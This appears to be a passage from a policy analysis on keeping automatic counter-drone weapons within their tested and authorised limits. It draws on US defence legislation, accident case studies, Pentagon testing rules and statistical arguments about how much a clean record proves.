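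The committee took most of its text from a bill by two Democratic senators, and the Republican majority accepted it. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. However, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill as that committee reported it in June, listed a pilot programme on "authentication and attribution of human authorization for consequential actions". Such technology could help prove that the named commander, and nobody else, signed an envelope. The research title of the December bill no longer lists the programme.

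Neither proposal was law by 8 December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, which still differed (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The House Rules Committee planned to take up the House version the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine the defence act with other bills, including one to keep the government funded (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one in some form.

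Section 113 of the House text of 8 December, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. It began as section 111 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That draft gave the Secretary of the Army 180 days to set standards for systems that protect ground vehicles, and another 90 to report to Congress on the standards and on equipment that might meet them. The systems would have to work together across a brigade and pass targets from a sensor on one vehicle to a weapon on another. The draft described their weapons as "capable of neutralizing threats with minimal operator intervention".

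The May draft set no duty to keep records, although it let the Secretary add any other appropriate requirement. A common log format and a shared clock would be sensible additions. When one vehicle detects a drone, a second identifies it and a third fires, each may hold only part of the evidence, and an inquiry can combine their records only if the track numbers and times agree.

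## Keeping actual use inside the limits

Compatible logs would also let a force check whether its crews still use an automatic mode within the limits that testers tried and a commander approved. Envelope discipline means keeping use within those limits over time. Authorisation alone isn't enough. If Halvik's commander approved a slightly larger sector every week, every shot would be authorised, but after a few months the system would be firing in places where nobody had tested it.

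### A check that two pilots stopped making

Investigators of a 2014 crash were able to measure this kind of drift unusually exactly. On 31 May a Gulfstream business jet failed to take off at Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the runway and caught fire, killing seven people. Its gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft, was on, and a routine check of the controls would have revealed this. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, the pilots had not completed that check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports two complete checks and says the pilots had flown together for 12 years.

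Nothing had gone wrong on the earlier flights, so each omission made the next one seem safer. Having a second pilot did not help, because both had the same habit. A mechanical safeguard that was supposed to keep the throttle levers from moving more than 6° while the lock was on also failed, and the crew got enough power to reach high speed on the runway. Other crews skipped the check too. NBAA's *Business aviation compliance with manufacturer required flight control checks before takeoff* (2016), a trade association's study of flight data that followed an NTSB recommendation, found that crews had skipped all or part of it before about 18% of nearly 144,000 flights.

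Halvik's duty officer faces a similar temptation to skip checks on the four activation conditions. If air traffic control has confirmed fifty times in a row that the airspace is closed, calling again during a raid seems like a waste of time. The jet's recorder had stored evidence of the pilots' habit flight by flight, but the habit was discovered only after the crash. A base that counted every month how often its duty officers completed all four checks would discover skipped checks much sooner.

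### Six ways that use drifts

| Form of drift | How it might start at Halvik | Routine against it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal by habit | The duty officer renews the window because it is about to end | A fresh reason for every renewal |
| Widened area | A drone passes just outside the sector, so the commander extends it | Consent of a second person for any widening |
| Emergency setting becomes normal | The commander lowers the required certainty on a foggy night and leaves it there | Automatic return to the old settings and to per-target approval |
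| New task | The force moves the interceptors to an inland refinery | New tests and a new authorisation |
| Untested update | The manufacturer installs a new classifier | No automatic fire until the new version passes its tests |
| Changed enemy | A new drone flies at 300 km/h, between the two speed bands | Review of the log after each raid |

Halvik's authorisation runs from 23:00 to 05:00, long enough for eighteen 20-minute windows. An officer who renews every window turns a 20-minute permission into a six-hour one. A useful reason for renewal contains new information, such as the number of drones still approaching and the time air traffic control last confirmed the closure, so "as before" is not enough. Officers can learn to fill in any form without thinking, so the base should also compare the times of renewals with the times of raids. If 60 of last month's 200 windows opened after the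 last drone had gone, the officers are renewing by habit, whatever reasons they gave.

Sectors tend to grow because people see the damage when a drone slips past the edge and hits a fuel tank, but have no record of a helicopter that survived because the sector was small. If the commander enlarges the area by 10% after each miss, it nearly doubles after seven misses (1.1⁷ = 1.95), without anyone having decided to double it. The second person should therefore compare the proposed area with the one that testers used, not with last week's. That person should also come from outside the base, for the reason the Gulfstream shows. If nobody suitable answers the telephone, the sector stays as it is and the crew approves shots outside it individually.

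An emergency setting is hard to give up once it has worked. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to a lesser role. The emergency mode in such a weapon is always easy to switch on. Halvik can reduce the temptation by making every loosened value expire when the commander's authorised window ends. The system then returns automatically to per-target approval, and reopening the envelope restores the original values. The return could come at a bad moment, so the console should warn the duty officer a few minutes ahead.

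Crews should practise returning to manual control. In a useful drill, the automatic mode shuts off while twenty simulated drones are approaching, and the crew has to take over. The drill tests the crew's skill and shows the commander how much the base has come to depend on the automatic mode. If the crew cannot cope at all without it, officers will renew the authorisation window whatever the rules require.

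Using a system outside its tested conditions can weaken the defence as well as endanger bystanders. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, Patriot was originally meant to stop Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Its designers expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place and then move. In the Gulf War, batteries faced Scud missiles for the first time and stayed in place for days. At Dhahran in 1991, a timing error that had built up over 100 hours led to a missed interception, and 28 soldiers were killed. The error would hardly have mattered in a battery that moved and restarted every few hours.

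An enemy can take a system outside its tested conditions even if the defenders change nothing. The review the morning after a raid should look for this. In the earlier example, about 32 of 40 attack drones met every bound. If the drones were independent, 26 or fewer would meet every bound by chance in only about 2% of raids. One such raid may be bad luck or bad weather, but two in a row suggest that the enemy has changed something. The reviewer should be someone who was not on duty, and occasionally someone from another base.

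### Triggers for suspension

The crew of USS Gettysburg had grown used to faulty equipment before the ship shot down a friendly jet. For weeks, the ship's data link had kept dropping out and its identification system had failed in different ways. According to Air Force Times, the carrier group left the identification faults essentially unaddressed, and TWZ reports that information about the failures did not properly reach senior officers. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he had failed to assess the total accumulated risk. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis combat system. People ordered the ship to fire, so the case is not evidence against automatic fire, but an automatic mode on that ship would have relied on the same faulty equipment.

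No single fault was serious enough to make anyone stop. A base can guard against this by deciding beforehand which events close the envelope and keep it closed. A reasonable list would include:

- a wrong engagement at any base that uses the same software version
- two near misses at one base within a week
- an identification or sensor fault that comes back within a day, even if it clears by itself each time
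- a drill in which supervisors miss more than an agreed share of planted errors
- a gap in the engagement log that nobody can explain

The commander should settle the list of events that suspend automatic fire before the first raid, because after a near miss in the middle of a campaign, someone can always make a good case that it was a one-off. Someone above base level should decide when automatic fire may resume. Until then, the crew can still approve individual shots, unless the fault could also mislead people, as a broken identification system can.

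Triggers can leave bases less well defended. In the earlier example of fifty bases, 1,000 openings led to about 1.5 wrong shots, so the first trigger would suspend autonomous interception at every base once or twice in that period. If the search for the cause took two weeks, many drones would get through. An enemy who learned the list of triggers might also try to set one off, for example by jamming the identification system every night. Both problems are good reasons to investigate quickly and to let bases resume once engineers have shown that the cause doesn't affect them.

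### The American rules on changes

The directive on autonomous weapons covers several of these forms of drift. It requires commanders of the regional and functional commands to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. Moving interceptors from the coast to a staffed refinery may therefore break the rules, even against a saturation attack, because the tests may have covered only open water. The directive also bans using an exempt system outside the exempt categories, or modifying it for such use, without approval.

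Changed software needs new tests, which work like this:

1. After the first operational tests, the force keeps collecting data from the system. It tests each later change to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse, with automated tools where feasible.
2. The tests look for new operating states. At Halvik, "envelope open without camera" would be one. The Pentagon's test office can order separate tests of each new or revised state.
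3. A change in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. An update that let Halvik's duty officer go straight from "suspended" to "envelope open" would be a small change in the code but could fall under this rule.
4. The organisation that owns the weapon monitors whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing. This applies even if the software stays the same.

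A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Because each change must be substantial to count, ten minor updates could together produce a different weapon without triggering a new review. The rule is also of little use for supervised defences against saturation attacks, which are exempt from the senior review and so may have no earlier approval for a change to exceed. Control over changes to these defences therefore depends almost entirely on the retesting rules. The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need does not apply to those rules, but much of the retesting happens only "as directed by" the test office.

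### How much a clean record proves

Commanders may be tempted to relax the limits because nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose a system has made no wrong engagement in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

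The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The last column of the table applies the limit to the fifty bases, whose 1,000 openings involve about 3,000 harmless tracks.

| Clean trials | Error rate could still be as high as | Wrong shots this would mean in 3,000 harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
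| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |

Three hundred clean trials sound impressive, but they show only that the error rate is below 1%. A single wrong engagement raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the force would then need some 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to people. A supervisor who catches all ten planted errors in a drill might still miss as many as one in four. (With so few trials the exact limit is 26%, slightly below 3/n.)

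The relevant trials are harmless tracks that the system could have fired at, because a correct shot at an attack drone doesn't show what the system would do when a helicopter appears. Halvik sees about three harmless tracks in a raid, so 30,000 would take 10,000 raids, or 27 years with a raid every night. The base can collect them much faster in quiet weeks by leaving the system in advice-only mode and counting the shots it recommends. With 2,000 harmless tracks a week, it would reach 30,000 in fifteen weeks. But quiet weeks include few of the aircraft most at risk in a raid, such as interceptors returning without a radio link.

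Even the right trials are rarely independent. All the tracks of one night share the weather, the software, the radar's alignment and often the same type of drone. A common correction from survey statistics is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tracks per night, and r measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the results of one night resemble each other. If 300 harmless tracks came over ten nights, 30 a night, and r is only 0.1, they count as about 77 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. If a fault affects either every track of a night or none, r is 1 and there are only ten independent trials. We can't estimate r from a record without errors, because every night looks the same.

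Software changes also reduce the value of old records because, strictly, the count starts again with every version. If Halvik receives a new classifier each month, it sees about 8,700 harmless tracks between updates, which is too few to show from live traffic alone that any version has an error rate below about 1 in 2,900. Replaying old recordings helps a great deal, because engineers can run 30,000 stored tracks through a new version without waiting for new traffic. But the recordings do not include drones that the enemy has yet to introduce.

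Near misses do little to lower the upper limit on the rate of wrong shots. Suppose that 3,000 harmless tracks produced 12 near misses and no wrong shots. Then 1 track in 250 reached the last safeguard, which worked all 12 times. That record is still compatible with a safeguard that fails 22% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 1 in 1,100, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 that the clean record gives on its own. Near misses are valuable because they show which safeguard is preventing wrong shots and because they occur often enough to reveal a trend. If they rose from four in October to eleven in November with the same amount of traffic, the chance of so large a rise without any real change would be about 6%. The force could act on that rise long before the first wrong shot.

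### The case for speed

All these routines take time, and drones that get through kill people. In November 2026, more than 1,100 of the drones that Russia launched at Ukraine overnight got past the defences. The published rates for that month imply that Russia launched about 2,700 jet drones in those attacks. If a software update raised the interception rate for jets by ten percentage points, each month of delay would let about 270 more of them through. At Dhahran, the software correction arrived the day after the attack. Before the attack, a rule adding two more weeks of testing would have seemed prudent.

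The Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This definition expressly excludes avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive also calls for forces to be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of November 2026 requires officials to report delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Vincent writes that it followed a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly flying in coordinated groups for long periods. The memo also addresses delays that have little to do with safety. According to Vincent, it gives the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how units request radio frequencies, and it aims to cut the time for approving tested software on military networks from months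 to days or weeks. A counter-drone task force is to collect technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place. That could make retesting faster without making it less rigorous, because a base would not have to repeat work that another base has already done.

The memo concerns requests to buy, field and use equipment, and does not tell commanders to widen the limits on automatic fire. But it promises that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones, and every bound in an envelope is a self-imposed restriction. An official who refuses a wider sector may wonder whether the refusal counts as a reportable denial, while one who agrees has nothing to report. The simplest correction would be for the same form to record the risk of action, so that an official who agrees also has to estimate how many harmless aircraft the new sector would expose to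 automatic fire.

The case for speed is also weaker at the bases the memo covers than in Ukraine. Most unauthorised drones over the United States carry no warhead, and civilian aircraft are nearly always nearby. A slow approval there usually means a drone takes more photographs. A wrong shot could do harm beyond the aircraft it hits, particularly abroad. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, and that an adversary might manipulate a weapon to cause such an accident.

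### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that orders much of the retesting, has lost most of its staff. Congress created it in 1983 after several scandals, including one involving failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes this to an internal review's finding that some of the office's functions were redundant, non-essential, not required by law and a hindrance to rapidly deploying the best systems.

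GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group, which would naturally cover ground-based drone defences, fell from 19 posts to 5. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. A letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), quotes the same audit but puts the original number of posts at 126. It also quotes the auditors' warning that weapons may now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff told the auditors that they were overseeing weapons outside their expertise, and for about two months they had no access to the central store of test data.

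In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials say that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. The armed services still have their own testers, and some of the office's work may well have been duplication. But relying on the services' testers is especially risky in drone defence, because forces want the equipment quickly and the fast routes receive the least outside scrutiny. According to the letter, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding route in February 2026, and the auditors were concerned that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests.

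Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The two-thirds budget cut that Arms Control Today reports came after this requirement. If Congress accepted both the cut and the Senate committee's June draft, the office would have to do more testing with less money.

### Which changes can go quickly

A force can reduce the conflict between updating quickly and testing thoroughly by matching the testing to the type of change. An update that only helps an interceptor steer towards its target cannot make the system target a helicopter, so a base could install it after a short check that nothing else has changed. A tighter limit can also take effect at once because it cannot cause additional wrong shots.

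A new classifier or a wider bound is different, because it can change what the system fires at. Halvik could replay its recordings through a new classifier overnight, then run it for a week beside the old one without letting it fire. The week would provide about 2,000 harmless tracks, which alone would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 670. But it would also test the classifier in current weather and traffic, and perhaps on the enemy's newest drone, none of which the recordings include. The old classifier would keep defending the base in the meantime, so Halvik would only have to wait a week for the improvement. If the old classifier hardly stops the new drones, even a week may be too long. The commander could then use the new one straight away to recommend shots, with an operator approving each one, and add it to the envelope when the week is over.
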